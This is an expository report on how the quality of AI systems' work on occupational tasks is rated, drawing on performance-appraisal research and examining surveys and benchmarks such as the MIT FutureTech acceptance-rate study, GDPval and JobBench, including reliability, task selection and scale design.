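# Rating the quality of AI agents' work across occupational tasks

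## Ratings of AI work and the study of job performance ratings

Developers and economists increasingly measure AI systems by giving them tasks from ordinary jobs and having the results judged by a person who has done the job or by another language model. The score is usually a percentage, such as "60% acceptable". Industrial-organizational psychologists, who study people at work, have researched this kind of judgement for about a century and call it performance appraisal. Much of what they have learned concerns the errors people make when they rate another person's work.

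### From one case summary to an occupation

Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, give the example of a worker with paralegal experience who reads an AI-written summary of a legal case and decides whether a manager would accept it. The worker uses a nine-point scale, on which 1 means that the summary needs complete rework, 7 that it is just good enough to use without edits, and 9 that it is superior work. Five summaries get scores of 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The acceptance threshold, the lowest score that counts as acceptable, is 7, so three of the five pass and the acceptance rate is 60%.

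Those five summaries are invented, but the scale and threshold come from *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a survey in which experienced US workers rated AI responses to thousands of text-based tasks. Each assignment has about five responses, one or two assignments represent a task, a set of tasks represents an occupation, and related occupations form a job family. In the legal job family, 49.8% of the AI responses were acceptable, compared with 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair. The legal figure summarizes 600 separate decisions about whether a manager would accept a particular piece of text as it stood, not paralegals' overall opinions of how good AI is at paralegal work.

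### Why someone has to write the task

The occupations and tasks come from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. O*NET lists 1,016 occupational titles and has data on 923 of them. It describes the work in these occupations with more than 19,000 task statements, each a short description of something that people in the job do. The data file *Task Statements* gives each statement's occupation code, its label of "Core" or "Supplemental", and the number of jobholders who supplied information about it. A separate hierarchy groups the same statements by type of activity, so an analyst can compare similar work across jobs. It has three levels, with about 2,000 detailed activities, 325 intermediate ones and 41 general ones.

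The task statements are very general. According to O*NET's *Paralegals and Legal Assistants*, paralegals help lawyers by investigating facts, preparing documents and researching precedent. A 2012 copy of the career page *Paralegals & Legal Assistants* lists one of their tasks as "Prepare for trial by performing tasks such as organizing exhibits." Neither a person nor a machine can carry out that instruction as written, because it comes with no trial or exhibits, and a rater would have nothing to compare the result with.

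Somebody therefore has to write a task instance, a concrete assignment that represents the general task. For the restaurant task "Prepare checks that itemize and total meal costs and sales taxes", Mertens and colleagues' instance describes a party of five whose server must write three checks by hand because the payment system has failed. It gives the price of every dish, separate tax rates for food and alcohol, and a half-price offer on appetizers. Two of the checks split a $12 calamari appetizer, so each should show $3 after the discount, but one AI response charged $6 on both. A rater could catch the mistake only because the instance supplied the prices. This also means that whoever writes the instance decides how hard the task is.

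### Four kinds of verdict

A rater can judge an AI system's deliverable, the finished piece of work, in several ways. The paralegal's 5 to 9 are scores on a scale. An acceptance verdict is a yes or no, which evaluators can get by setting a threshold on a scale or by asking raters directly. Raters for the *Remote Labor Index* (2025), a benchmark of freelance projects, decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's deliverable as the commissioned work. They compare it with a human professional's version and forgive minor flaws of the kind that version also contains.

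Evaluators can compare AI work with human work instead of rating it on a scale. For *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark covering 44 US occupations, experts in each occupation ranked unlabeled deliverables from people and AI models, spending over an hour on each comparison on average. Such comparisons produce a win rate or, in *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a win-tie rate, which is the share of AI outputs that the judge ranks above or level with the human expert's work.

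The remaining kind is a rubric total. A rubric is a list of criteria, often weighted, and the total is the sum of the criteria that the deliverable meets. People, programs or language models can check the criteria, according to *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out digital work.

These verdicts can't be converted into one another. The National Research Council's *Pay for Performance* (1991), a review of appraisal research for the US government, distinguishes norm-referenced ratings, which rank employees against each other, from criterion-referenced ratings, which hold each employee to a fixed standard. AI evaluations also use both kinds. Whether an AI's memo beats a human's depends on how good the human's memo is, so a winning memo can be unfit to send and a losing one can be usable. A 50% win rate therefore doesn't imply a 50% acceptance rate.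 Rubric scores differ from acceptance too, since a contract can earn 90 points out of 100 and still name the wrong buyer.

### Error, reliability, agreement and validity

Whatever form the verdict takes, it can be wrong, and psychologists describe how with a simple equation:

observed score = true score + error

The true score is the average rating a piece of work would get if suitable raters could score it anew an unlimited number of times. Measurement error is the difference between that average and the actual rating. Gorman (2021) notes in *Debunking the Myths of Performance Appraisal/Management* that Wherry and Bartlett applied this idea to performance ratings in 1982. Suppose the five case summaries have true scores of 5 to 9, and the worker's ratings are off by one point on four of them.

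| Summary | True score | Error | Observed score | Accepted at 7? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −1 | 4 | No |
| B | 6 | +1 | 7 | Yes |
| C | 7 | 0 | 7 | Yes |
| D | 8 | +1 | 9 | Yes |
| E | 9 | −1 | 8 | Yes |

The errors cancel, so the average is 7 with or without them, but the acceptance rate is too high. Three summaries deserve to pass and four do, because an error gave B the extra point it needed, while the errors that lowered scores affected A and E, which were far from the threshold. Errors that average out to zero can still change a percentage when much of the work is close to the threshold.

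Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects differences in the work. The true scores here have a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 2, and the errors add 0.8, so reliability is 2 divided by 2.8, or about 0.71. The true scores of real work are unknown, so researchers estimate reliability by having raters score the same work more than once. Each response in the data that Lyu and Thompson analyzed was rated by only one worker, so there is no way to tell how much of the score is error.

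Inter-rater agreement is how often, or how closely, different raters' verdicts on the same work match. It can be poor even when reliability looks fine. If a second rater scores every summary two points lower than the first, giving 2, 5, 5, 7 and 6, the order and spread stay the same, but only one summary passes and the two raters reach the same verdict on just two of the five. A steady tendency to score low doesn't affect comparisons when one person rates everything, but it adds error when different people rate different pieces of work. Consistency within a rater also doesn't guarantee agreement between raters. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) had three language models code 55 research papers five times each, and on one question the models repeated their own answers 95% to 100% of the time. The study treats disagreement between raters as a separate quantity, which these figures don't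 measure.

Validity is how well the evidence supports the conclusion that someone draws from a score. The National Research Council illustrates it with a test that US military psychologists built during the Second World War to choose aircrew. People who scored well on the test did well in bombardier training. Several years into the war, poor results on bombing runs prompted a follow-up, which found no correlation between test scores and hitting the target. Similarly, a panel of raters could consistently and in full agreement give case summaries high ratings for fluent prose, even though the summaries misreported what the court had decided.

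### A century of appraisal research

Scoring is only one part of performance appraisal in companies. *Performance Appraisal/Management*, a 2018 teaching handout from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), describes a process in which managers set expectations with employees, review their results and reward them. Psychologists have studied the scoring more than the other parts.

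The earliest instruments were graphic scales, on which a supervisor rated a quality such as leadership by marking a line labeled with numbers or adjectives. Decades of research found that the ratings tended to be high, clustered together and varied from one supervisor to the next. Psychologists blamed the form because they thought a bare line gave the rater too little guidance. In 1963 Smith and Kendall introduced behaviorally anchored scales, whose points carry concrete examples of performance. Other designers tried to hide the scoring from the supervisor. On a forced-choice form, the supervisor picks which of several equally flattering descriptions fits the employee best, and someone else calculates the score.

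Work on scale formats did little to improve ratings. Landy and Farr, who had developed such scales themselves, reviewed the evidence in 1980 and called for a moratorium on further research into formats. In 1991 the National Research Council reported a consensus that the type of scale makes very little difference, as long as its dimensions and anchors are clear.

Researchers turned instead to how raters think. Borman found in 1987 that supervisors think about their staff in broad terms such as initiative, maturity and technical proficiency. If so, supervisors who rate specific behavior may be reconstructing it from a general impression. That would help explain halo, the spread of an overall impression into ratings of separate qualities. Training for raters had mixed results.

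Another possibility was that supervisors could rate accurately but preferred not to. In a 1987 study of the US Navy, most raters said they thought about the consequences of a high or low rating before filling out the form, then wrote whatever would bring about the outcome they wanted, such as a promotion for a deserving subordinate. Most studies also find that supervisors rate more generously when pay or promotion depends on the ratings than when the ratings are used only for research, although some find no difference. *Performance appraisal and performance management* (DeNisi and Murphy, 2017), a review of 100 years of research on performance ratings, places the heyday of this research in the *Journal of Applied Psychology* between 1970 and 2000.

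### The argument over abolishing ratings

By the mid-2010s, Eli Lilly, Adobe and Gap had dropped annual performance ratings. In 2016, psychologists and personnel managers debated in print whether other employers should do the same.

The case for abolishing performance ratings rested partly on how little they had improved after nearly a century of new scales and training programs. Supervisors also disagree about the same employee. The usual estimate for the reliability of one supervisor's rating is 0.52, from a 1996 analysis that pooled 40 studies. Some researchers think that figure is too low, and Shen (2014) replies that anyone can test their challenge. Scullen and colleagues found in 2000 that only 21% to 25% of the variance in ratings came from the person rated. *Selection tests work better than we think they do* cites this result as a reason not to confuse ratings with performance. Outside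 the laboratory, there is often no way to tell a lenient supervisor from one with an excellent team. Organizations also seldom reward managers for accuracy, and a harsh rating can damage a working relationship for a year.

Defenders of ratings replied that managers judge their staff with or without a form. Some companies that announced the end of ratings still had managers enter a recommended percentage raise, which is still a rating. Written comments are less reliable than numbers, and simple counts of output or attendance miss too much of the job. Averaging several raters' scores also makes ratings more reliable. If one rater's reliability is 0.52, the standard formula gives about 0.81 for the average of four equally well-placed raters who judge independently. Those who wanted to abolish ratings answered that few employees have four such supervisors, and that colleagues or customers see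 a different side of the person.

Both camps had a low opinion of a single supervisor's score, but they disagreed about whether to repair performance appraisal or abandon it. Kevin Murphy, who had argued for abolishing it, later took a milder position. In *New approaches to dealing with performance management*, submitted in 2023, Murphy and DeNisi accept that both managers and employees dislike appraisal but argue that getting rid of it is not the answer.

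### How far an AI system resembles an employee

*Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026) concludes that evaluating an AI agent, like reviewing an employee, takes more than one judge and one score. The judging itself is very similar in both cases, since a judge compares a piece of work with a standard and the result depends on the judge as well as the work. In *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), human reviewers scored an agent's recorded interviews. The two-week batch a recording came from explained 1.4% of the variation in scores, while batch and reviewer identity together explained 16.2%.

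Ratings of AI work are less like job performance ratings in the motives of the raters. A supervisor knows the employee, has to keep working with them, and may have budgets and favors to consider. GDPval's experts ranked work without labels, and Mertens and colleagues did not tell their raters that AI had written the responses. Much of the appraisal literature on office politics therefore does not obviously apply to ratings of AI work, though paid online raters are tempted to click through quickly.

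Evaluators of AI systems have a great advantage over those who rate employees because they can repeat the work being rated. An employee works through a given year only once, but an AI system can attempt the same task a hundred times, and as many raters as the budget allows can score each attempt. Evaluators can therefore separate variation in the system's performance from the raters' errors. The abolitionists' practical objection to averaging then loses most of its force, although evaluators may not use this opportunity. It is also less clear what is being rated than in an employee's review. The 60% figure in Mertens and colleagues' survey pools 41 language models, whereas an annual review covers one person.

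Finally, an appraisal covers a person's conduct over months, whereas most AI evaluations judge single pieces of work done on request. These evaluations more closely resemble job-sample tests, in which a candidate performs part of the job under observation. Such tests measure what people can do when someone is watching, while supervisors' ratings may depend more on what people do day to day. Hunter's 1983 analysis of human workers, reported by the National Research Council, found a correlation of only 0.35 between job-sample test scores and supervisors' ratings after correcting for unreliability. It also found that the ratings depended about twice as much on employees' job knowledge as on their performance in the job-sample test.

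## Choosing the tasks, the outputs and the people who rate them

The 60% acceptance rate in the survey by Mertens and colleagues, of the MIT research group FutureTech, depends on how they selected the tasks and turned them into assignments, which models they tested, and who judged the work. GPT-4 selected the tasks, GPT-5 turned them into assignments, and 41 language models answered them. Paid workers decided whether the assignments were realistic and how good the answers were.

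The figures here come from the July 2026 version of the paper, which covers 6,648 tasks, 12,078 task instances and 60,845 ratings. Mertens and colleagues posted a preliminary version in April with different results, based on about 17,000 ratings of roughly 3,000 tasks.

| Step | Who decided | Tasks left |
|---|---|---|
| O*NET's list of tasks | US Department of Labor | 18,786 |
| A language model could save over 10% of the time | GPT-4 | 11,768 |
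| The task fits into a self-contained text assignment | GPT-5 | 11,536 |
| A qualified worker rated answers and passed the quality checks | Workers and researchers | 6,648 |

The results therefore rest on about 35% of the tasks in O*NET.

### Which tasks GPT-4 kept

The first filter was meant to remove tasks that a language model can't help with, such as purely physical ones. Mertens and colleagues asked GPT-4 to estimate how much time a worker of average skill would save on each task by using a powerful text-only model, with no change in quality. They kept a task if the estimated saving was more than 10%. Eloundou and colleagues, who used a similar method in 2024 to classify jobs' exposure to AI, had required 50%.

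The lower threshold admits many tasks that are only partly about text. One example in GPT-4's instructions, in the 10% to 25% band, is a scientific experiment in which the model helps document the protocol. The survey can therefore include a laboratory task because of the paperwork it involves.

GPT-4 also estimated whether a model could help a worker, which is an easier test than the one the raters later applied, whether the model's output could stand in for the worker's own. In *Self-Building Benchmarks*, del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler (2025) applied a much stricter filter. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet list the tools and materials that each task absolutely requires, and they kept a task only if a practical exam in it could run on text alone, without tools. Of 2,058 core tasks in management, business and finance, and computing and mathematics, 149 passed, or about 7%. Those are mostly desk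 jobs, so one would expect their tasks to pass more often than tasks in the economy as a whole, where GPT-4's looser filter kept 62.6%. Most of the tasks in the MIT survey probably involve more than text when people do them at work.

Using GPT-4 to remove physical tasks also affects comparisons between occupations. In installation, maintenance and repair, the remaining tasks all involve some reading or writing, so that job family's high acceptance rate doesn't measure whether AI can do physical repairs.

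### How a task became 150 words

For each remaining task, GPT-5 wrote six instances of up to about 150 words each. Each instance had to describe a single situation, suit an experienced worker's skill level, and not read like an exam.

GPT-5 then checked the instances. It rejected those that required anything besides text, such as actually sending an email, and those that referred to information missing from the assignment. It also estimated how much of the O*NET task each instance covered. The instructions for this estimate give the example of home health aides, who help clients bathe, eat and dress. Writing a procedure for helping clients eat covers at most 10% of that task, because the aide's job is to give the help. GPT-5 replaced instances that failed, with up to ten rounds per task to get enough valid ones. The 232 tasks that still had too few, about 2%, were left out.

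So nearly every task that GPT-4 had let through could become a text assignment. In one published example, the O*NET task "Train people in computer system use," for network administrators, becomes an assignment to design a training session for 25 staff who are moving to new Microsoft accounts, with a lab exercise, a quiz and a plan for people who resist the change. In another, helping students with their coursework outside class becomes an outline for a 30-minute video call about a literature essay. In both cases the model plans the work, and nobody has to hold the session or deal with the student. Planning is part of teaching, but an acceptable plan is counted in the results as a success on the task.

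GPT-5 wrote every assignment and was also one of the 41 models that answered them. It may set out problems in a way that suits its own answers, but the survey has no assignments from another author to check this against.

Before seeing any answers, a worker had to confirm that they understood the assignment in an instance and that it was realistic and representative of the task. If they couldn't, the survey permanently dropped that instance and gave them another. No task ran out of instances as a result. This check helps filter out assignments that a language model would wrongly classify as plausible, although each decision depends on one worker's opinion. The survey collects ratings for at most two instances per task, and 1,313 of the tasks have only one so far, so an odd instance can make up half or all of the evidence about a task.

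### One short answer from each model

The 41 models came out between June 2023 and August 2025, and range from Llama-2-7B, a small model from the first year, to GPT-5. Mertens and colleagues chose them to cover different sizes, ages and kinds of license, so the mix doesn't match what people were using at any particular time. Lyu and Thompson point out that the acceptance rate depends on that mix. About 52% of the ratings are for models classed as frontier models, meaning the best available in their period. Even the newest model was eleven months old when this wave of data collection ended in July 2026.

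Every model got the same prompt, with default settings, and answered once. The prompt assigned the model the occupation in question and limited the answer to 700 words. The model had no files or software and couldn't ask questions or revise its answer after feedback. The survey therefore measures single text answers rather than the work of AI agents, which use tools and work in many steps, and which could do either better or worse on the full version of the same tasks.

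The length limit is a poor fit for some of the assignments. By the workers' estimates, the median instance would take a person 2.75 hours, and a tenth of them would take 25 hours or more. One assignment, which takes about four hours, is to prepare a project presentation of 10 to 12 slides. Another, which takes about a week, is to design a nine-month leadership program at a manufacturer with 1,200 employees. A person would hand in the slides or a long document, while the models handed in a page or two of text. Mertens and colleagues accept that the limit may have hurt answers to the longer tasks, but note that 84% of answers were under 600 words. The limit could also have helped the models, if raters expected less of a page of text than of a week's work.

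### The workers

Mertens and colleagues began recruiting on September 22, 2025, through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid research studies. Participants had to live in the United States, have an approval rating of at least 75% on the site, and have worked in the occupation for at least six months. The experience rule excluded 13.7% of those who tried to take part. The researchers mostly relied on participants to report their own experience, but could verify it directly for some participants in some occupations. Those participants' responses did not differ meaningfully from the others'.

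The survey asks how a manager would view each answer, so the raters have to guess at someone else's standard. Six months in a job is not long to learn that standard, because a rater that new may not have seen much of the work that managers there send back.

Participants chose a task from a list for their occupation, so a task entered the data only if a qualified person on Prolific picked it. In July, 4,888 tasks in the pool still had no usable ratings. These may not be a random sample of the pool, because participants may well have picked tasks that they knew and found easy to judge. That would make the ratings more accurate but leave unusual work less well covered.

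Each worker rated five models' answers to one instance. In the separate extract of the survey that Lyu and Thompson used, 9,171 workers gave 45,796 ratings, almost exactly five each. The number of independent opinions is therefore closer to a fifth of the number of ratings. A worker may score all five answers low because the worker is strict or because the instance is hard. Mertens and colleagues group each worker's ratings together so that their margins of error account for the link between those ratings, but this can't separate the two causes.

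The survey didn't mention AI, so raters' opinions of the technology couldn't affect their ratings, as long as they didn't guess that AI was involved. When Lyu and Thompson adapted the questionnaire for language models, they attributed each answer to a colleague.

The order of the answers can also distort ratings, because a mediocre answer can look better after a bad one. Workers saw the answers in a fixed order until February 4, 2026, and gave 12,640 of the ratings that way. After that, the order was random. The curves that Mertens and colleagues fitted to the two sets of data imply acceptance rates of about 59% and 61% for a task of median length, so the fixed order had little effect on the overall acceptance rate, but it made acceptance appear to fall faster as tasks got longer.

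### What the quality checks removed

The questionnaire contained four attention checks, and Mertens and colleagues excluded the 11.6% of participants who failed more than one. They also removed people who spent very little time on the pages, contradicted themselves, gave implausible estimates of how long the task takes, gave nearly the same score to everything, or said they lacked the information to judge the answers. In total, they discarded about 43% of their initial data and replaced it with new responses.

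The researchers excluded a lot of data, but the result doesn't seem to depend on how many attention checks they allowed people to fail. Also excluding people who failed exactly one check would have removed 24,680 of the final ratings, or 41%, and left the headline figure almost unchanged. At the median task length, the fitted acceptance rate is about 61% for these people and 60% for those who failed none.

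The other rules are harder to assess in this way. Removing uniform scores, for instance, excludes people who click through without reading, but it also excludes a careful worker who thought all five answers were equally good. Together, the checks leave attentive raters who found the assignment clear and saw differences between the answers. They are sensible people to ask, but they may not be typical of everyone who would receive such work in an office.

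### Whose work the average represents

Every rating counts equally in the 60% figure, so an occupation's influence depends on how many tasks O*NET lists for it, how many of those passed GPT-4's screening, and how many workers rated them, rather than on how many people have the job. Management accounts for 6,510 ratings, while farming, fishing and forestry account for 175. Five job families (management, education, business and finance, computing and mathematics, and office support) make up 49% of the total.

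An average that represented the workforce would need weights. An analyst could use employment figures to give more weight to common jobs, and ratings of task importance to give more weight to the tasks that matter most in them. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026), a study of the skills that people write for AI agents, uses employment figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics and O*NET's ratings of how important each task is to its occupation, which are available for 17,951 task statements.

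It is unclear how much this would change. When Lyu and Thompson weighted every task equally, and then every occupation, the workers' acceptance rate moved by at most half a percentage point, but neither scheme uses employment. The rates for job families range from 49.8% to 69.0%, so reweighting whole families could not move the average outside that range. Reweighting occupations or tasks within a family could in principle, if the common ones had very different rates from the rest.

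### Many short tasks or a few long ones

The short format made a survey of this size feasible. A worker can read a 150-word assignment and five one-page answers in a single sitting, but could not do so if each answer were a spreadsheet drawing on a dozen source documents. Other evaluators have used fewer, larger tasks.

Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) built *JobBench*, a set of 130 tasks in 35 occupations. They started from a survey in which more than 1,500 workers said which of their duties they would like AI to take over, and recruited people with experience in the occupations to help draft and refine the tasks. One task, for a reporter, is to compare water-quality data, government guidance and health surveillance data from different years, find where pollution exceeded the legal limits, and assemble a package of material for publication. The tasks come with 502 reference files in all, some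 of which conflict with each other. AI agents get up to an hour, can search the web and run programs, and hand in finished files.

Each task has about 36 yes-or-no criteria on average, grouped into chains, and an agent earns the points for a chain only if it meets every criterion in it. A language model checks the work, so human experts' judgment affects the scores through the criteria, whereas in GDPval experts look at the deliverables themselves. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.7 running in Claude Code, earned 45.9% of the points on the harder half of the tasks.

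Other deep benchmarks produce even lower numbers. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) contains more than 1,000 long tasks in 55 fields, developed with over 250 industry experts. Its designers defined the fields with reference to O*NET and the federal list of occupations. On the hardest tier, agents fully passed less than 1% of tasks on average. A reader of the headline figures alone could conclude that AI does 60% of occupational tasks, or almost none. The evaluations differ in their models, tools, scoring and difficulty all at once, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of these.

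Selection is still a problem when the tasks are detailed. Li and colleagues kept a task only if their trial runs, taken together, had met more than 90% of the criteria in its rubric. This removes tasks with criteria that are impossible to meet because of a mistake, but it also removes legitimate tasks that no current agent can do. The tasks are also ones that workers want to hand over, which may differ in difficulty from those they would rather keep.

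What breadth buys is precision. Suppose that the true acceptance rate is 60%, and that an evaluator draws tasks at random and gets one yes-or-no verdict on each. The standard error of the estimated rate is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / number of tasks)

With 130 tasks, the standard error is 4.3 percentage points, so the 95% margin of error is about ±8 points. With 6,648 tasks, the margin is about ±1 point. But the formula accounts only for chance variation in which tasks are sampled. If putting all the necessary information into the assignment makes the work easier and raises acceptance by 10 points, the estimate from the larger sample will still be 10 points too high, despite its small margin of error.

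The MIT survey's choice of tasks that AI can help with and its tidy, self-contained assignments probably raise the acceptance rate. Its older models, single attempt and lack of tools probably lower the rate compared with what the best systems of 2026 could achieve. We can't tell from the survey alone which effect is larger. Comparisons within the survey, such as between older and newer models, are more reliable because the same assignments and rules apply to both.

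Even a dataset with thousands of tasks can have only a few for each occupation. The extract that Lyu and Thompson used has 5,149 tasks in at least 680 occupations, an average of fewer than eight per occupation, and JobBench averages fewer than four. Such small numbers are a weak basis for judging how well AI does a particular job.

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026), which maps existing agent benchmarks onto O*NET, recommends that designers aim for broad coverage, realistic and complex tasks, and fine-grained evaluation. A fixed budget forces trade-offs among these goals, but combining the two kinds of study can reduce them. An evaluator could draw a few hundred tasks at random from a broad survey, build full versions with real files, and have experienced workers rate AI output on both versions. The difference between the two acceptance rates would show how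 much the short format raises or lowers the rate, and the evaluator could then correct the figure for the thousands of tasks that exist only in short form.

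## Turning a judgement into a score

Once a rater has read an AI system's budget memo, the evaluator needs a way to record the rater's opinion. The rater might mark a point on a scale, choose between two memos, or go through a list of criteria. Appraisal researchers spent decades comparing these kinds of instruments, and AI evaluators now use versions of most of them. The National Research Council stresses that people do the measuring and a scale is only their tool. A good instrument can still get different people to answer the same question.

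### Building a scale out of examples

If a scale shows only the numbers 1 to 9, two raters can both give a memo a 6 and mean different things. Smith and Kendall's anchored scales address this problem by including examples along the scale. People who know the job supply the examples, and the designers keep only those that others who know it understand in the same way. The finished scales usually have five to nine points.

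A project for the US Army shows how much work this takes. Sadacca, Kralj and colleagues (1994), in *The Development of Performance Evaluation Scales for First-Level Army Civilian Supervisors*, began by collecting critical incidents, which are short accounts of notably good or bad work. In seven four-hour workshops, 93 supervisors wrote 841 accounts, about nine each. The researchers asked them to describe what the person in each account did, along with the background and the consequences.

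The next step is to sort the incidents into dimensions, such as planning or discipline. Three psychologists each sorted the first 350 or so incidents alone, then met to agree on a set of categories. They tried these on two more batches of about 250 and changed the definitions where they had sorted the same incident differently.

Then a second group, which had no part in the sorting, receives the incidents and the names of the dimensions and assigns each incident to the dimension it seems to fit. Psychologists call this retranslation, because it resembles checking a translation by having someone else translate it back. If the second group chooses a different dimension from the first, either the incident or the dimension is unclear. The second group also scores how good or bad the behavior in each incident is. The average score sets the incident's place on the scale, and the spread of the scores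 shows whether people agree about it. Incidents that both groups assign to the same dimension, and whose scores agree closely, become anchors. The Army project ended with 13 scales for one kind of job.

To illustrate the last steps with invented figures, suppose finance managers have written incidents about budget memos, and one dimension is how well the memo explains the gap between planned and actual spending. Ten other managers re-sort the incidents and score them from 1 to 9. The designer keeps an incident if at least eight of the ten put it under this dimension and the standard deviation of their scores, a measure of spread, is 1.5 or less.

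| What the memo does | Managers who put it here | Average score | Standard deviation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports a $40,000 overspend on travel and gives no reason | 9 | 2.1 | 0.9 | Anchor at 2 |
| Blames the cost of flights, without separating higher fares from extra trips | 9 | 5.0 | 1.1 | Anchor at 5 |
| Traces $25,000 to extra trips and $15,000 to higher fares, and explains which will recur | 10 | 8.1 | 0.7 | Anchor at 8 |
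| States the overspend in the first sentence | 5 | 6.2 | 1.2 | Dropped |
| Names the sales manager as responsible | 9 | 4.8 | 2.7 | Dropped |

Half the managers thought stating the overspend first was a matter of clear writing, so that incident failed the sorting test. Nearly all agreed on how to sort the sentence about the sales manager, but some found it usefully frank and others unprofessional. A rater can now place a new memo between the three anchors. A memo that separates fares from trips but doesn't say which cost will recur falls between the 5 and the 8.

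The agreement rule makes the scale clearer, but it also removes whatever professionals disagree about, such as whether a memo should assign blame. That question may matter a good deal to the person who has to send the memo. According to the National Research Council, measurement experts had a related concern that critical incidents can leave out important behavior.

The method also takes a lot of work. The memo needs further scales for the accuracy of its figures and the quality of its advice, and a legal summary needs a different set. Collecting hundreds of incidents for each of the 6,648 tasks in the MIT survey would be impractical. Evaluations that broad have to use one general scale for every task, so its wording has to make sense for both a lesson plan and a restaurant check.

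### How much the format matters

Despite this effort, anchored scales did not clearly produce better ratings than simpler scales built with the same care. Landy and Farr's 1980 review, which called for the moratorium on format research, also found that using more than five points did not improve reliability, and that reliability fell with fewer than three points or more than nine. The MIT survey's nine-point scale is therefore at the top of the workable range, and a five-point scale would probably have been as reliable.

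One weakness of the evidence that format hardly matters is that some studies used Smith and Kendall's method to find the dimensions for all the scales they compared, as the National Research Council notes. In a 1973 study of 537 department store managers, for instance, both rating forms had the same dimension definitions. Such a study can show whether printing examples next to the points helps, but not whether it helps to ask people who know the job what good work consists of, because both forms already draw on their answers.

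The other weakness is how researchers judged the ratings. Hoffman, Gorman and colleagues (2012), in *Evidence for the Effectiveness of an Alternative Multisource Performance Rating Methodology*, point out that most format studies counted high ratings, or similar ratings across dimensions, as errors, even though some teams are excellent and some people are good at several things. Later research found that these supposed errors are only weakly related to accuracy, and sometimes positively. Hoffman and colleagues therefore consider the case against redesigning scales dubious, and cite a handful of studies with better measures where new designs helped.

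They also tested their own design, the frame-of-reference scale. It defines each dimension and gives a few examples of effective and ineffective behavior, followed by several statements to rate. It doesn't tie the examples to particular points on the scale, because raters tend to mistake an anchor for something they must literally find in the work. A rater using the travel anchors above might not know how to score a memo about overtime.

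In a field study, staff rated their managers, who were entering an executive MBA program, on seven dimensions. They used an ordinary form for 131 managers and the new one for 190. Ratings on the new form distinguished better between dimensions and contained less error. The two groups enrolled in different years, and other parts of the questionnaire also changed, so the form may not explain the whole difference. A laboratory study avoided some of these problems by comparing ratings with known levels of performance. Raters using the new scale were more accurate than a control group and about as accurate as raters who had received frame-of-reference training, which teaches a shared standard.

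Other research suggests that the wording of a scale affects ratings. *Does Benchmarking of Rating Scales Improve Ratings of Search Performance*, a study of people who work with search dogs, cites evidence that verbal descriptions make ratings more reliable and valid than numbers alone. But *Effects of verbally labeled anchor points on the distributional parameters* found that commonly used labels were more negative than people believed, which pushed ratings toward the high end. If "fair" sounds too negative, few raters will use it, and the percentage of work rated above a given point will rise even though the work hasn't improved.

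Examples can also narrow a rater's attention. The National Research Council reports some evidence that raters notice the behaviors printed on the scale and miss others that matter. Someone checking whether the memo separates fares from trips might not notice that the total is wrong.

Clear definitions may help more in AI evaluation than in an ordinary company. Hoffman and colleagues expect a common frame of reference to help most when raters are a mixed group with little experience of evaluating others. Thousands of online participants who have never met and have worked for different employers fit that description fairly well.

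### Two questions on one scale

The scale that Mertens and colleagues use has one set of descriptions for every occupation. In short form, they are:

| Score | Editing the response needs | Quality if it needs no edits |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Substantial or complete rework | – |
| 4–6 | Some revision | – |
| 7 | None | Meets the minimum requirements |
| 8 | None | Comparable to an average worker's |
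| 9 | None | Better than an average worker's |

Scores up to 6 reflect how much work is left to do. A response that needs no more work scores 7 or higher, depending on how it compares with what an average worker would produce. Of all responses, 40% scored 6 or below, 10.3% scored 7, 22.7% scored 8 and 27% scored 9.

The two questions will often have the same answer, but they don't have to. Suppose a budget memo has a sharper analysis than most analysts could manage and one wrong figure in a table. It needs an edit, so it belongs somewhere from 4 to 6, yet it is better than an average worker's memo, which suggests a 9. No score fits both facts. A rater who goes by the editing will give it a 6, which means not accepting it, while a rater who goes by the comparison may accept it with a 9.

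The scale also assumes that an average worker's output needs no edits, which is false in jobs where managers routinely correct drafts. In those jobs, a response can match an average worker's without being ready to use, and the rater has to decide which half of the description for 8 to apply.

Average scores, such as the survey's mean of 6.92, are hard to interpret for the same reason. Going from 6 to 7 means the work no longer needs edits, while going from 8 to 9 means it has become better than the average worker's, and there is no reason to think these are equal improvements in quality. It is better to report the percentage of scores at or above a given point, which avoids this problem. Asking about edits and about the average worker in two separate questions would be better still, and would take raters only a few more seconds.

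Asking raters to predict a manager's view discourages them from marking work down because they would have phrased it differently, and it resembles the decision that determines whether work gets used. But a rater can judge the work correctly and still mispredict the manager. Two paralegals may spot the same weak paragraph and disagree only about whether a boss would mind. A rater who finds a mistake that a busy manager would probably miss can also honestly give the response a 7, because the score measures whether the work would get past a manager, which isn't quite the same as whether it is right.

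### How GDPval compares AI work with an expert's

*GDPval*, built by researchers at OpenAI, avoids describing levels of quality at all, because its experts only rank pieces of work against each other.

The researchers chose nine sectors that each account for more than 5% of US GDP. From these they picked 44 occupations that consist mainly of digital work and have the highest total earnings. They recruited people with at least four years of experience in their occupation, and 14 on average. Applicants had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz, and about a tenth were accepted.

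These professionals wrote 1,320 tasks, based on work they had done in their own careers. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable that a professional produced. The deliverables include spreadsheets, slide decks, design files and videos. Reviewers checked each task five times on average, looking at, among other things, whether another person in the occupation could do the job with the information provided. The median task takes four hours. The requests are more detailed than much of what people receive at work, which helps the models. When the researchers cut the requests to 42% of their length on average, leaving out hints such as where to find a figure, GPT-5 did worse.

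The published comparisons by human experts cover 220 of the tasks, five from each occupation. An expert from the occupation reads the request and the files, ranks the unlabeled deliverables, and explains the ranking in writing. Each model attempted each task three times, and three experts judged each attempt, for a total of nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. Each comparison takes over an hour, so evaluating one model takes about as many hours as a person works in a year.

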